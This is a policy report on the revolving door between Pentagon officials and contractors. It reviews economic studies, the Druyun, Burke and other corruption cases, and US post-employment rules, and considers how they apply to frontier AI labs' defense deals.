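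The 2021 audit, which used 2019 data, appears to be the latest official count. GAO has since studied a related subject, retired officers who work for foreign governments. The Pentagon had more than 793,000 civilian employees in January 2025 and has since cut that number (GAO 2026). There appears to be no official count yet of how many of the employees who left now work for contractors.

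## Whether hiring former officials wins contracts

GAO's tax records show that large contractors hire former officials, but not whether the hires bring in business. A simple comparison would mislead, because a company that expects a large Navy contract has good reason to hire a retired Navy captain to help run it. The contract would then follow the hire even if the company would have won without him. To rule this out, economists track the same company before and after a hire. They also look for events outside the company's control, such as a war, a death or a government shutdown, that changed its ties to government or the money available.

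### Before and after the hire

Emery and Faccio checked whether 420,153 people in top positions at 12,869 American companies between 2000 and 2018 had previously worked at any of 187 federal agencies. In an average year, about 52 percent of the companies had at least one former official in a top position, and 18 percent had one who had joined within two years of leaving an agency. More of these recent leavers came from the Defense Department than from any other agency. Half of all the recent leavers changed jobs within about five weeks.

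Emery and Faccio then compared each company's contracts with an agency before and after it hired someone from that agency. In simplified form, their model is

contracts from the agency this year = effect of time since the hire + usual level for this company and agency + level for this agency and industry this year + level for this company this year + remainder.

The usual level for the company and agency accounts for lasting advantages, such as a head office near the agency. The industry level accounts for changes that help every competitor, such as a larger shipbuilding budget, and the company level accounts for a year in which the company does well across government.

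In the year after hiring someone who had recently left an agency, a company was 81.7 percent more likely to win a contract from that agency than it had been three or more years before the hire, and the value of its contracts was 91.5 percent higher. Companies that hired people who had left the agency more than two years earlier showed no such gains.

However, most of the rise came before the new executive arrived. In the year before the hire, the company was already 75.0 percent more likely to win a contract. That could mean officials favored a company they hoped to join, but Emery and Faccio think it more likely that companies hired people to help carry out contracts they had just won.

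Researchers looked for signs that officials had explicitly traded contracts for later jobs, and found few. Presidential appointees who moved to companies in the year after an election had probably expected to lose their jobs, but their future employers had won no more contracts than usual in the two years before. The researchers also found nothing suspicious at companies in more corrupt states or with a history of misstating their accounts. But presidential appointees rarely choose between bids. Program managers and contracting officers do, and they are mostly missing from the data, which cover only top corporate jobs. Most of the former officials GAO found at contractors had been mid-ranking. The tests are therefore weakest for the officials with the most direct say over a purchase.

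Comparing similar companies helps separate the effect of a hire from contracts the company already expected. Emery and Faccio paired each company that hired an official who had recently left government with a company that never made such a hire, matching them on industry, assets, profitability and market valuation. In this comparison, contracts still rose after the hire, but the rise before it was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

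The pairing cannot account for differences in the companies' plans, though. A software firm's decision to start selling to the Army may lead it both to hire an Army official and to win Army contracts. Emery and Faccio call their main findings "descriptive in nature". They also expected the gains to disappear when the former official left the company. Contracts did fall three or more years after the departure, but not by a statistically significant amount.

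The results fit access and inside knowledge better than the hope of a future job, without separating the first two.

### Price increases after the award

Emery and Faccio estimate that the revolving door cost the government nearly $30 billion, based on what happened after companies won their contracts. They explain that a company can bid low to win and then ask for a higher price once the work is under way. Someone who knows the agency's procedures and decision-makers could be very useful for this.

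They estimate that companies without a recent leaver at the top obtained a price increase on 0.86 percent of their contracts, and that the average increase was 188 percent of the original value. With a recent leaver, the figures were 2.10 percent and 238 percent. The companies with recent leavers signed contracts originally worth $813 billion over the 19 years, so the added cost is

(2.10% × 238%) − (0.86% × 188%) ≈ 3.38%, and 3.38% × $813 billion ≈ $27.5 billion.

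That is about $1.4 billion a year across the whole government. The estimate assumes the hires caused the entire difference. It also applies per-contract averages to a dollar total, so the true cost is lower if prices multiply mainly on small contracts. A contract whose price almost triples has probably grown in scope, so part of the money may have bought extra work.

Emery and Faccio tested one innocent explanation, that companies hire former officials when they expect complicated contracts, whose prices tend to change. If so, the effect should be strongest in cost-plus contracts, in which the government reimburses the company's costs and adds a fee. They found it only in fixed-price contracts, which agencies tend to use for simpler work. This makes the innocent explanation less likely, but it also means the $27.5 billion figure provides little evidence about expensive research and development.

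### The spending surge after September 2001

Companies whose political ties predate a sudden rise in Pentagon spending did not form them in expectation of that money. *The Lion's Share* (Ağca and Igan, 2023) studies the surge that followed the September 11 attacks and the start of the war in Afghanistan, when defense contracts rose from $170 billion in fiscal year 2002 to $212 billion in 2003. It compares companies with and without political ties before and after the surge, using contracts from other agencies as a check.

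The often-quoted result, which Ağca and Igan report in an article for the website ProMarket, is that contracts grew by 55 percent at companies with board ties to the Pentagon and by 14 percent at companies without them. If both groups had started with the same amount, the connected companies would have ended up with about 36 percent more (1.55 ÷ 1.14). For a company with the median $1.9 million in contracts before the surge, the difference was $767,000.

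These figures are less certain than they look. Ağca and Igan's 2015 draft put the growth at 93 percent for connected companies and 5 percent for the rest. The gap between the groups fell from 88 percentage points to 41 as they revised the work. The draft also claimed that the connections caused the growth in contracts, while the published abstract says the data "do not allow identification of a causal link".

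The draft defines a tie loosely, counting a company as connected if one of its directors had worked in the armed forces or had sat on another company's board with someone who had worked in the armed forces. Even so, fewer than 1 percent of the defense contractors in the draft had a tie, so the comparison is between a small group of unusual companies and all the others.

During the surge, connected companies may also simply have been the ones the Pentagon needed for a war. Ağca and Igan tested this mainly for companies that lobbied. The gains went largely to smaller companies and those with weaker operating performance, and came largely through contracts that received less scrutiny. That would be surprising if the Pentagon had been picking the most capable suppliers, though a small company with poor profits might still make a part that no one else does. They report similar evidence for board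 ties, and conclude that the evidence mostly, but not entirely, supports favoritism over merit.

The gaps for lobbying and campaign donations were similar in size. Contracts grew by 47 percent at companies that lobbied and 11 percent at those that did not, and by 40 percent at companies that donated and 12 percent at those that did not. A company does not need a former official to lobby or donate, so contracts may have grown faster at politically active companies in general. In the 2015 draft, however, board ties and lobbying each still predicted larger contracts when Ağca and Igan put both in the same model, while donations did not.

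The study mainly supports the explanation that former officials help companies win contracts through their access to government. Because it records ties but not when companies formed them, it cannot show whether a director had favored the company while still in government. It also cannot separate the effect of a director's contacts from the effect of their advice on how to write a winning bid.

### Rank and country

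A company does not choose when a well-connected executive dies, so its own plans are unlikely to explain a drop in its contracts afterwards. In *Political Connections and Government Contracting*, a working paper on public contracts in 27 countries from 2009 to 2017, Cumming, Javakhadze and Suleymanov (2024) used deaths and retirements as tests and report that the results support their main findings. Retirements are a weaker test, because an executive may retire when business is declining.

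In the defense sample, companies whose management included former military personnel from the buying country received contracts worth about 40 percent more. The difference was 88 percent for high-ranking former officers and 26 percent for lower-ranking ones. This fits the idea that access matters, since a retired general knows more of the people who award contracts. But prominent companies may attract both generals and large contracts, which could also explain the difference by rank.

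The average for 27 countries may not apply to the United States. Across all contracts, not just defense, the effect of a connection on contract value fell from 63.4 percent to 9.2 percent when the buying government's effectiveness rose by one standard deviation, a typical difference between countries. The effect was also larger for foreign companies (54 percent) than for domestic ones (29 percent). Cumming and colleagues had expected this because governments know less about foreign bidders. If that is the reason, some of the advantage would come from former officials giving buyers useful information, not from favoritism.

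### Startups and the 2019 shutdown

The recent study closest to the AI market is Eliet-Doillet's unpublished *From D.C. to VC* (2025), which covers federal awards generally, not just defense. It identifies 416 former officials who joined 340 venture capital firms and became lead investors in, or directors of, 1,057 startups. Software companies were the largest group.

To get around the problem of expected contracts, she uses the government shutdown that began in December 2018. A dispute over a border wall left about 800,000 federal employees on furlough or working without pay for 35 days, and some quit. Startups in industries that sold to the worst-hit agencies then had more former officials to draw on, for reasons unrelated to the startups' prospects. She estimates that having a former official as lead investor or director brought a startup nearly $1 million more in federal awards over five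 years, compared with an average award total of $0.26 million in the sample.

This is probably the literature's best attempt to isolate cause and effect, but it has limits. The estimate uses only investments made within a year of the shutdown. Defense was not among the nine departments the shutdown disrupted, so former Pentagon officials may account for little of the result. An agency that loses staff may also change how it buys, which could affect startups' awards directly. At least three-quarters of the startups received no federal money, so a few large awards drive the average.

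The gain also may not come from anything the former official does for a startup. Eliet-Doillet found that startups the venture firm had backed before the official joined did not gain significantly, while those it backed afterwards received $0.82 million to $2.47 million more. She attributes this to former officials being good at picking startups that will appeal to the government. The evidence for this is modest, though, because the estimates for the earlier investments were $0.74 million to $0.86 million, which overlaps with the range for the later ones.

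One case in the paper shows how picking, expertise and contacts can go together. Rachel Slaybaugh, a nuclear scientist, designed a research program at the Department of Energy that included the reactor startup Radiant. She joined the venture firm DCVC in 2022 and helped lead an investment in Radiant that March. Before then, Radiant had held a $50,000 Air Force contract. In 2023 the Air Force and the Energy Department each awarded it about $1.3 million. Eliet-Doillet presents this as expertise put to good use and does not suggest anyone acted improperly.

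Her paper does more than the others to separate the effect of an official's personal contacts from that of their knowledge. The one-year ban on senior officials contacting their old agency often covers only their own unit, so they may still contact other units of the same department. During that year, startups won almost no first awards from their hire's old unit, though they did win them from other units and departments. Awards from the old unit began only after the year ended. Knowledge of procurement rules would have been as useful during the ban as after it, so the pattern suggests that personal access matters too.

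The test appears to apply the one-year period to everyone in the sample, though the ban covers only senior officials and the sample also includes junior ones. Something else must explain the delay for the junior officials. There was also no unusual rise in awards in the two years before a hire, which counts against the idea that startups were rewarding officials for past favors.

### Patents, securities enforcement and lobbying

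Evidence from other parts of government more often points to officials who favor a future employer. According to Emery and Faccio, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that patent examiners who had granted a company more patents were more likely to get a job there. Companies that had hired at least one former examiner filed nearly 30 percent of all patent applications, so many examiners could realistically hope for such a job. This supports the idea that the hope of a future job influences officials' decisions. However, the correlation alone could also arise if companies hire the examiners who best understand their technology, and those examiners find their applications easier to approve.

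Emery and Faccio also report that Tenekedjieva (2020) found a similar pattern among insurance commissioners, who were lenient in their financial oversight before moving to the industry. By contrast, deHaan and colleagues found that SEC lawyers who went on to specialist defense firms had been tougher. That result supports Che's argument that ambition can make officials strict, but it cannot show whether the lawyers were trying to impress future employers or were simply good at their jobs.

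A study of credit-rating analysts suggests how both findings can be true. Kempf (2020) tracked 245 analysts who rated securities at Moody's. Investment banks generally preferred to hire the more accurate analysts, but an analyst who had been lenient toward a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. An acquisition official could likewise build a general reputation for rigor while going easy on the one company she hopes to join, and that favor would not show up in a study that measured only her average toughness.

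The clearest evidence on the value of contacts comes from lobbying. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists lose significant revenue when the senator they are connected to leaves office, according to Ağca and Igan. The lobbyist's knowledge of legislation doesn't change when the senator leaves, so the lost revenue must reflect the lost contact. The lobbyist also usually has no control over the senator's departure.

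Emery and Faccio list this study among the evidence that officials trade favors for jobs, but access explains the result better, because the loss comes long after the lobbyist has left the senator's staff. The study also measures only what clients pay, and they may pay for a meeting that changes nothing.

These studies provide little evidence about the remaining channels. They follow people who move to industry, but a stake kept in a company or a shared outlook can also bias an official who never does.

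### How far the results apply to AI purchases

Emery and Faccio's data end in 2018, before the frontier labs were selling to the Pentagon on any scale. The award types they list are ordinary contracts, not the other transaction agreements the Pentagon used for its 2025 deals with the labs. Price increases on fixed-price contracts may therefore matter less for AI. The comparable opportunity under other transaction agreements is follow-on production work, which none of the studies measures.

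The startups in Eliet-Doillet's sample sell the government products similar to those of the AI labs, but they are much smaller. An extra $1 million matters a great deal to a company with $8.6 million in new investment, the median in her sample, and much less to OpenAI or Google. A former official who can explain procurement rules is also worth less to a company that can afford a legal department to do it. But the labs are newer to defense work than Raytheon or Northrop Grumman, so they may have more to learn from former officials.

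The conditions in which Ağca and Igan found the largest gains resemble the AI market. Funding was rising quickly, and connected companies did best where contracts received less scrutiny. Pentagon spending through other transaction agreements has also grown quickly, and GAO worries that these agreements weaken oversight. This is a reason to expect connections to matter in AI purchases, though the evidence comes from one surge in spending more than twenty years ago.

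The agreements that the Pentagon gave OpenAI in June 2025 and Anthropic, Google and xAI in July all had the same $200 million ceiling, regardless of how many former officials each lab employed. Follow-on contracts may differ, but some would be secret, and an economist would have only a handful of labs to compare, whereas Emery and Faccio had thousands of companies.

Former officials at the labs, and lab employees who enter government, may also influence how much AI the Pentagon buys, as well as which labs it buys from. An overall increase would benefit all the labs, including those that hired no former officials. Emery and Faccio's model compares firms within the same industry, agency and year, so it would not detect even a large effect of hiring if the whole industry shared it.

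## Scandals in which officials traded decisions for jobs

In a few cases, prosecutors have shown that an official favored a company while arranging to work for it. Contract statistics can show that a company did better after hiring an official, but rarely why. Prosecutors can sometimes find out why, because they can obtain emails, question witnesses under oath and offer a lighter sentence in return for a confession.

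### Darleen Druyun and Boeing

Darleen Druyun was the Air Force's second-ranking acquisition official from 1993 until she retired in November 2002. The fullest account of how Boeing hired her is the statement of facts that the U.S. Department of Justice (2004) published when Michael Sears, the company's chief financial officer, pleaded guilty to helping her break the law.

The first favors Druyun sought were for her family. In 2000 she asked Sears to help her daughter's boyfriend, and then her daughter, get jobs at Boeing. The company hired the boyfriend in September and the daughter in November, and the two later married.

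By 2002 Druyun was overseeing negotiations to lease 100 Boeing 767s, converted into tankers for refueling other aircraft in flight, for about $20 billion. In August she told Sears that she was thinking of retiring. He said he wanted to discuss a job at the right time, and she answered that she first had to finish some work involving Boeing. On September 3 her daughter sent Sears an encrypted email with "Please do not forward" in the subject line, urging him to recruit her mother before Lockheed Martin did. Two days later the daughter sent a list of what her mother wanted, ideally something like chief operating officer of the defense division. She said her mother couldn't talk yet because of the tanker lease, and that Sears should call on October 1.

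On August 26, Druyun formally recused herself from all Air Force matters involving Lockheed, as the rules required. A similar recusal for Boeing would have taken her off the tanker deal, but she did not file one.

On October 17 Sears met Druyun for half an hour in a private room at Orlando airport. She had accepted a job at Lockheed by handshake the day before. She told him that she had not recused herself from Boeing matters and so should not be discussing work there, but they went on to discuss a job at Boeing, including the salary, signing bonus and start date. The next day Sears reported a "non-meeting" to Boeing's other top executives and recommended offering her $250,000 a year and a $50,000 bonus. On October 22 Druyun sat in a Pentagon meeting about the terms of the lease and a fair price for the aircraft. She did not recuse herself from Boeing matters until November 5, the day she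 met Sears again to discuss much the same offer.

Boeing's executives had considered conflicts of interest and picked a post in missile defense because that business lay outside the Air Force's acquisition process. According to an email Druyun later sent Sears, an Air Force lawyer reviewed the offer and concluded in December that it complied with the rules. In the same email, she dated their first talks to November 5 and left out the Orlando meeting, so the lawyer may never have heard about it.

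In the summer of 2003, members of Congress and journalists began asking about the lease and the job. A conservative research group in Washington found that Druyun had also agreed to sell her house to a Boeing attorney working on the lease, HeraldNet reported. Boeing hired outside lawyers to investigate. Before they interviewed her, Druyun sent Sears her version of events, and he replied that it was "Precisely as I can recall." In October, Sears admitted to the Orlando meeting only after Boeing's counsel showed him his calendar and his email about it. Boeing fired both in November.

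Druyun pleaded guilty in April 2004 to conspiring to violate the conflict-of-interest law, but insisted that she had never favored Boeing in a negotiation. That summer she failed a lie detector test and changed her account. Government Executive's *Ex-Pentagon procurement executive gets jail time* (2004) lists the four decisions she then admitted tilting:

| Year | Decision | Her reason |
|---|---|---|
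| 2000 | Paid Boeing $412 million to settle a claim on the C-17 transport plane | Her future son-in-law was seeking a job there |
| 2001 | Chose Boeing over four competitors for a $4 billion upgrade of C-130 avionics | Boeing had given him the job |
| 2002 | Paid Boeing $100 million, more than necessary, to restructure a contract for NATO radar planes | Both relatives worked there and she was considering it |
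| 2002 | Agreed to a higher price for the tankers than she thought appropriate | A "parting gift" to her future employer |

Three of the four decisions involved jobs for her relatives, and the first two came before she had discussed a job for herself. A rule about where an official may work next would not have covered those two. Lawyers disputed whether hiring her relatives had broken the law on gifts to officials.

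Druyun's confession may not be wholly reliable. Prosecutors were unhappy with her cooperation under a plea agreement that also shielded her daughter from prosecution (Los Angeles Times 2004), so she had reason to admit more. But the timing fits at least one of the admissions. She and Boeing worked out the radar-plane deal three days after her daughter wrote to Sears that her mother was "VERY, VERY excited" about a job at Boeing (Los Angeles Times 2004).

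The judge sentenced her to nine months in prison, seven months in a halfway house or home detention, and a $5,000 fine, a tenth of her signing bonus. He could have given her 16 months. Government Executive's *Air Force acquisition chief won support of ex-colleagues before sentencing* (2004) reports that he cited letters of support from former colleagues, all written before she admitted favoring Boeing. The Pentagon had described her as a tough negotiator, and like the credit-rating analysts in Kempf's study, she may well have been one with companies other than her future employer.

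Sears got four months in prison, according to JURIST's *Former Boeing CFO sentenced* (2005). The Air Force never leased the tankers. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million, then a record for a defense contractor, with $565 million to settle civil claims and $50 million as a criminal penalty. In return, prosecutors agreed not to charge the company.

Boeing's $615 million settlement is a poor measure of what Druyun's favors cost the public. It also covered Boeing's use of documents from its rival Lockheed in a competition to launch satellites, and the two sides agreed on a total without valuing its parts. The documents ran to more than 22,000 pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Boeing to Pay United States Record $615 Million to Resolve Fraud Allegations* (2006). Paul McNulty, the deputy attorney general, whose office had earlier prosecuted Druyun and Sears, conceded in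 *Statement of Deputy Attorney General Paul J. McNulty before the Senate Committee* that Druyun's admissions did not establish "any direct or specific loss", and the government could not say how much lower an honest price would have been.

### Admiral Burke and Next Jump

Robert Burke, one of the retired four-star officers in Hartung and Fisher's count, had commanded American naval forces in Europe and most of Africa. Next Jump, the company that hired him, sold workforce training. It had run a pilot program for a small part of the Navy until 2019, when the Navy ended the contract and told the company not to approach Burke directly about contracts.

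Next Jump's two chief executives, Yongchul "Charlie" Kim and Meghan Messenger, met the admiral in Washington anyway in July 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Retired U.S. Navy Admiral Sentenced to Six Years in Bribery Scheme*, they agreed that he would steer a contract to Next Jump in exchange for a job. In December he ordered his staff to award the company $355,000 to train personnel in Italy and Spain. He then tried and failed to persuade another admiral to hire the company. He joined Next Jump in October 2022 at $500,000 a year, with 100,000 stock options.

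The $355,000 contract was worth less than one year of his salary, so Next Jump could only have come out ahead if more work followed. Prosecutors alleged that the company was buying an advocate inside the Navy, and that one of the executives hoped for a contract in the "triple digit millions" to train much of the service.

Investigators learned of the arrangement after a former lover of Burke's filed a complaint. At his trial in May 2025, prosecutors played parts of his interview with investigators. They also presented evidence that he had left the job talks off his ethics disclosures and implied that they began months after the contract. The jury convicted him of bribery, conspiracy, a financial conflict of interest and concealing material facts. In September the judge sentenced him to six years in prison and ordered him to pay $322,850 in restitution.

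Burke had asked the judge to tell jurors that a "mixed motive" was not corrupt unless corruption was its primary purpose. The judge refused because no precedent required the instruction and its wording would confuse jurors, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *United States of America v. Robert P. Burke* (2025). The question matters beyond this trial because an official who thinks a company's product is good and also wants a job there can almost always cite the product's quality as the motive.

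The executives' first jury deadlocked in 2025, and a second acquitted them of every charge in May 2026 (Associated Press, *Jury acquits 2 business executives of bribing Navy admiral for government contract*, 2026). Neither jury learned of Burke's conviction. The executives' lawyers argued that Kim had wanted to hire Burke whether or not Next Jump won a contract, had told many people about the plan, and had relied on the admiral's assurances that the talks were proper. This account of the defense comes mainly from the lawyers themselves, in Bantz (2026), *How 2 Execs Won 'Extraordinarily Rare' Navy Bribery Acquittal*. The written job offer and contract were not enough to convict the executives. Their acquittal is compatible with Burke's conviction because bribery depends on each person's intent and the separate juries heard different evidence.

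An appeals court upheld Burke's convictions on September 18, 2026, despite an error in the jury instructions that may have hurt him (Lyskawa, 2026, *DC Circ. Affirms Navy Admiral's Conviction, Citing Atty Error*). At the April hearing, one judge had said she could not understand why the trial court let prosecutors cut 45 minutes from his interview (Dreid, 2026, *DC Circ. Quizzes Gov't On Ex-Navy Admiral's Bribery Case*).

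Burke's prison term was eight times as long as Druyun's, although his contract was far smaller. Druyun had pleaded guilty to a conflict-of-interest offense, which does not require proof of a bargain, whereas a jury found that Burke had taken a bribe.

Another Navy official was sentenced to six years in September 2026 for bribery and tax fraud, according to *Former Naval Official Sentenced to Six Years for Bribery Scheme* (McClallen, 2026). The tax charge suggests the official took money, which is the more common kind of corruption, rather than a promised job.

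### Melvyn Paisley and Operation Ill Wind

Melvyn Paisley, a former Boeing executive, became an assistant secretary of the Navy in 1981, with authority over research and engineering. He left in 1987 and became a consultant to defense companies. In 1991 he pleaded guilty to bribery, conspiracy and theft of government property. He had helped an Israeli drone maker win Navy work in exchange for secret payments. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

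His case came out of Operation Ill Wind, a federal investigation that led to dozens of convictions. It began in 1986, when a contractor's employee reported that a consultant had offered to sell him inside information on a bid. The employee agreed to record his conversations, and investigators later tapped the phones of consultants and officials. They could therefore hear deals being made, whereas investigators in the Druyun case had to reconstruct her deal from emails and a confession.

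Paisley's career shows why separating job offers from other rewards can be artificial. A consultant who used to run the Navy's research can receive fees for advice, introductions or old favors, and the invoice may look the same for each.

### The JEDI and Booz Allen cases

In 2017 the Pentagon was planning a cloud-computing contract called JEDI, worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A product manager on the project, who had worked for Amazon before joining the government, negotiated a job with Amazon while still helping to plan the purchase. He recused himself that October but gave a false reason, and left for Amazon soon afterwards.

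The Pentagon's inspector general reported in 2020 that he had committed ethical misconduct and lied about the talks. Prosecutors declined to charge him. The inspector general also concluded that his brief early role had not been substantial and had given Amazon no advantage. The Pentagon chose Microsoft for the contract in 2019 and cancelled it two years later.

The company's loss doesn't prove that he never tried to help it. Oracle, which had failed to qualify for the competition, argued in court that his conflict of interest had tainted the process, and lost. The conflict was clear, but no one has shown that it affected the decision.

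The Booz Allen case involved inside information, and no one has shown that the official did the company any favors while in office. Joselito Meneses retired from the Air Force as a lieutenant colonel in May 2008, after serving as a deputy chief of information technology. Booz Allen hired him in San Antonio in April 2011. At 9:28 on his first morning at work, he emailed four colleagues pricing and staffing data from an Air Force contract that the firm planned to bid for, according to POGO's *Booz Allen Suspension*. He had brought the data on a hard drive.

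A Booz Allen employee reported the email to the legal department, and the company withdrew from the competition. The Air Force proposed barring the company's San Antonio office, Meneses and the four recipients from government contracts. Meneses sent the email even though he had left the military almost three years earlier and had just attended at least six days of orientation and training, some of it on ethics. Prices from a multiyear contract can still be useful to a bidder when the contract is near its end.

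### Why some cases can be proved

Sears's emails included a salary, a bonus and a start date. The record in Burke's case included his contract, his later salary and his false statements about when the talks began. Each official was still making decisions that affected the future employer. Timing matters most for the conflict-of-interest offense, because an official commits it by working on a matter while negotiating a job with a company that has a stake in it.

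The cover-ups helped prosecutors too. If Druyun had recused herself in September and told the truth, she would probably have gone to Boeing without a criminal record, and no one would have learned about her favors in the 2000 and 2001 contracts. Investigators learned of them from her confession, not from examining the contracts.

If an official in her position had never written to Boeing or asked for anything, but had been generous in the hope of a later reward, the tanker price would have looked like her professional judgment. Boeing would have approached her after she retired, and the emails would have shown an ordinary recruitment. This is the tacit channel in DeChiara and Schwarz's model. An official who favors a company because she shares its outlook leaves even less evidence, since she could truthfully deny seeking a reward.

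The proven cases probably overrepresent people who were explicit, careless or unlucky, and they may mislead readers about how bias usually works. But they do show that some senior officials will change large decisions for a job worth a few hundred thousand dollars, or for a relative's job.

### Do few convictions mean few offenses?

Federal prosecutors brought nearly 23,000 white-collar and official corruption cases in fiscal year 2003. Twelve involved revolving-door allegations, and two of those led to convictions, according to POGO's *The Politics of Contracting*. POGO gives the share as 0.5 percent, but 12 in 23,000 is 0.05 percent. The two convictions do not include Druyun's, because she pleaded guilty the following year. The Pentagon's inspector general keeps no tally of allegations, so the department has no running count to compare with the 2003 figure.

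The number of convictions depends on more than the number of offenses:

convictions = offenses × chance that someone reports one × chance that prosecutors can then prove it.

Two convictions could result from two offenses if investigators caught and proved every one, or from 200 if someone reported one in ten and prosecutors could prove one in ten of those.

None of these cases began with a routine check of a disclosure form or a contract file. Burke's former lover complained, a contractor's employee set off Ill Wind, and a colleague reported Meneses. Reporters, members of Congress and a private research group pursued Druyun, and Oracle pressed the JEDI complaint because it wanted the business. Druyun said she had a lawyer's clearance, and Burke left the job talks off his forms. This suggests that an offense usually stays hidden unless someone with inside knowledge or a reason to investigate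 comes forward, so a low rate of detection is more plausible than a high one.

That evidence is also biased, because cases that the paperwork prevents never become scandals. Druyun's recusal from Lockheed matters is a small example, and thousands of officials may have done the same without anyone writing about it. Emery and Faccio also found few signs of explicit trades, at least among senior people. Explicit trades may therefore be rare even if many go unnoticed. Neither the court cases nor the contract data show much about tacit trades.

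## United States cooling-off rules and their gaps

Druyun and Burke committed their offenses while still in office. American law also limits what officials do after they leave, mostly by restricting whom they may contact and about what, not where they may work. The main statute, section 207 of the federal criminal code, dates from 1962. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees executive-branch ethics rules, notes in *18 U.S.C. § 207* that none of the statute's seven restrictions stops anyone from accepting a job with any employer. Congress has since added other rules, one of which bars some officials from accepting pay from a contractor for a year.

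### The rules

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it bars | How long | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime contact ban (section 207) | All former executive-branch employees | Contacting the government for someone else about a matter they worked on personally and substantially | Life | Up to a year in prison, or five if willful, or a civil penalty |
| Two-year contact ban (section 207) | Same | The same, for matters pending under their authority in their last year | 2 years | Same |
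| One-year contact ban (section 207) | Generals, admirals and civilians above a pay threshold | Contacting their old agency for someone else to seek any official action | 1 year | Same |
| Pay ban (41 U.S.C. 2104) | Officials in listed roles on contracts above $10 million | Taking pay from that contractor | 1 year from the role or decision | Up to $50,000 plus twice the pay; for the company, up to $500,000 plus twice the pay |
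| Ethics opinion letter (section 847 of the 2008 defense act) | Senior and acquisition officials with certain roles in purchases above $10 million | Taking a contractor's pay without first asking for a government lawyer's written opinion | 2 years | The contractor can lose the contract or the right to compete for others |
| Lobbying ban (section 1045 of the 2018 defense act) | Generals, admirals and equivalent civilians | Lobbying senior officials on Pentagon matters | 1 year for one and two stars, 2 years for three and four | None in the section |
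| Recusal while job-seeking | Serving officials | Working on matters that affect a company they hope to join | Until the talks end | Same as the contact bans |
| Foreign-government ban | Intelligence officers in sensitive posts | Security work for a foreign government | 30 months, or permanently for a few countries | Up to five years in prison |

"Contact" here means a communication or appearance meant to influence an official on someone else's behalf, which lawyers call representation. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*, the lifetime ban applies only if the matter already involved a specific company or person when the official worked on it. Giving advice, making a recommendation or making the decision can all count as working on it. The two-year ban can cover a contract the official did not work on, if it was pending under her authority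 and she knew or should have known that. For Cabinet secretaries and a few others, the one-year ban lasts two years and also bars them from approaching top appointees in other agencies.

The pay ban covers a short list of jobs. The U.S. Code's *Prohibition on former official's acceptance of compensation from contractor* lists the contracting officer, the official who chose the winner, members of the evaluation board, heads of the evaluation teams, and program managers and their deputies. It also covers anyone who personally decided to award a contract, approve a payment, settle a claim or set overhead rates above the $10 million threshold. The one-year ban runs from the role or decision, not from the day the official leaves. Someone who chose a contractor in January and retired in December would have about a month left to wait.

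An official may also immediately join a division or affiliate of the contractor that makes a different kind of product. An official who managed a contract with Google's cloud business could probably join Waymo, the self-driving car company with the same parent. The exception would rarely help anyone going to OpenAI or Anthropic, since each sells much the same product throughout the company.

Ethics opinion letters are meant to settle such questions in advance. The Pentagon has about 3,000 ethics counselors, who have 30 days to answer each request. According to GAO, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2014 that the department was not keeping all the letters it should. By 2019 the department had improved, and counselors in the inspector general's sample had issued 97 percent of their opinions on time. A contractor may start paying a former official 30 days after she asks for a letter,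 even if none has arrived.

A letter's usefulness depends on how well the request describes the job, and Pentagon officials told the auditors that some requests lacked detail. Some contractors received generic letters and sent candidates back for new ones. Recipients can also ignore the advice they get. In 2015 a court sentenced a former Air Force captain to two consecutive three-year terms of probation after he sought government business for his new employer, which his letter had told him he could not do.

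An official who starts looking for a job while still in government must stop working on matters that would directly and predictably affect a prospective employer's finances. Officials who take part in competitive purchases must also report contacts from bidders about jobs, including unsolicited ones, and either reject the job or withdraw from the purchase. A bidder can face penalties if it continues job talks with an official it knows has not complied. Seven of the eight weapons makers in GAO's survey required a recusal letter before considering a serving Pentagon employee for a job. None of the four commercial suppliers did, and the survey included no frontier AI labs.

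Section 207 bars senior officials, for a year after they leave, from helping a foreign government influence American decisions. The newest rules are stricter limits for intelligence officers, which Congress added in 2022 after former NSA staff had worked on hacking operations for the United Arab Emirates. They also cover work for companies that a foreign government controls or largely finances, and they are permanent for a short list of countries that includes China and Russia. None of these rules would stop an intelligence officer from joining an American lab.

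### Ethics pledges

Presidents have sometimes gone further than Congress by making their political appointees sign an ethics pledge. President Obama's 2009 executive order required one, and Presidents Trump and Biden each wrote their own. According to POGO's *Defense Lobbying Ban Might Drain Pentagon Swamp*, Trump's first pledge barred appointees from lobbying their former agency for five years. He revoked it as he left office in January 2021, before the ban could have expired for anyone.

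Biden's pledge was stricter than the statutes in one respect. It barred senior appointees, for a year after leaving government, from lobbying behind the scenes in support of contacts they were barred from making themselves. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. He does not appear to have replaced the pledge that year, which left appointees subject only to the statutory rules.

A president can end a pledge at any time. The pledge also never covered the career civil servants and military officers who run most purchases, so its end does not affect retiring generals.

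### A three-star general joins a lab

A hypothetical Army lieutenant general spends her last two years in uniform running a large command. One of its programs buys a system from a frontier AI lab under a prototype other transaction agreement worth up to $50 million. A civilian official chooses the lab, and a colonel manages the work. The general approves the program's goals and, after a bad test, recommends continuing it. She then retires and becomes the lab's head of defense strategy.

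The lab can probably pay her from the first day. Her general oversight of the program is not a role the pay ban lists, and she did not personally make the award. If she had chosen the lab herself, she would have had to wait a year from that choice. She needs to request an ethics opinion letter at least 30 days before her first paycheck, and she should have recused herself from the program as soon as she began talking to the lab.

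**In month one**, she may not contact anyone in the executive branch about the lab's agreement, a ban that lasts for life. She may not ask anyone in the Army for anything on the lab's behalf. She also may not lobby generals, admirals or political appointees anywhere in the Pentagon, or lobby senior White House staff about a Pentagon contract.

She may still tell the lab's team which arguments tend to persuade the colonel who runs the program, as long as she does not reveal non-public information. She may lobby Congress for a bigger AI budget. She may also call a Navy captain about a new product, because the one-year ban covers only her own service (the Navy counts as a separate agency) and the lobbying ban does not cover contact with officers below the rank of rear admiral.

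In **month thirteen**, the one-year contact ban has ended, so she may pitch a new product to Army colonels and career civilian executives. The lobbying ban still bars her from pitching to generals and political appointees for another year. The two-year ban still covers the other programs that were pending under her command in her last year, even those she never looked at.

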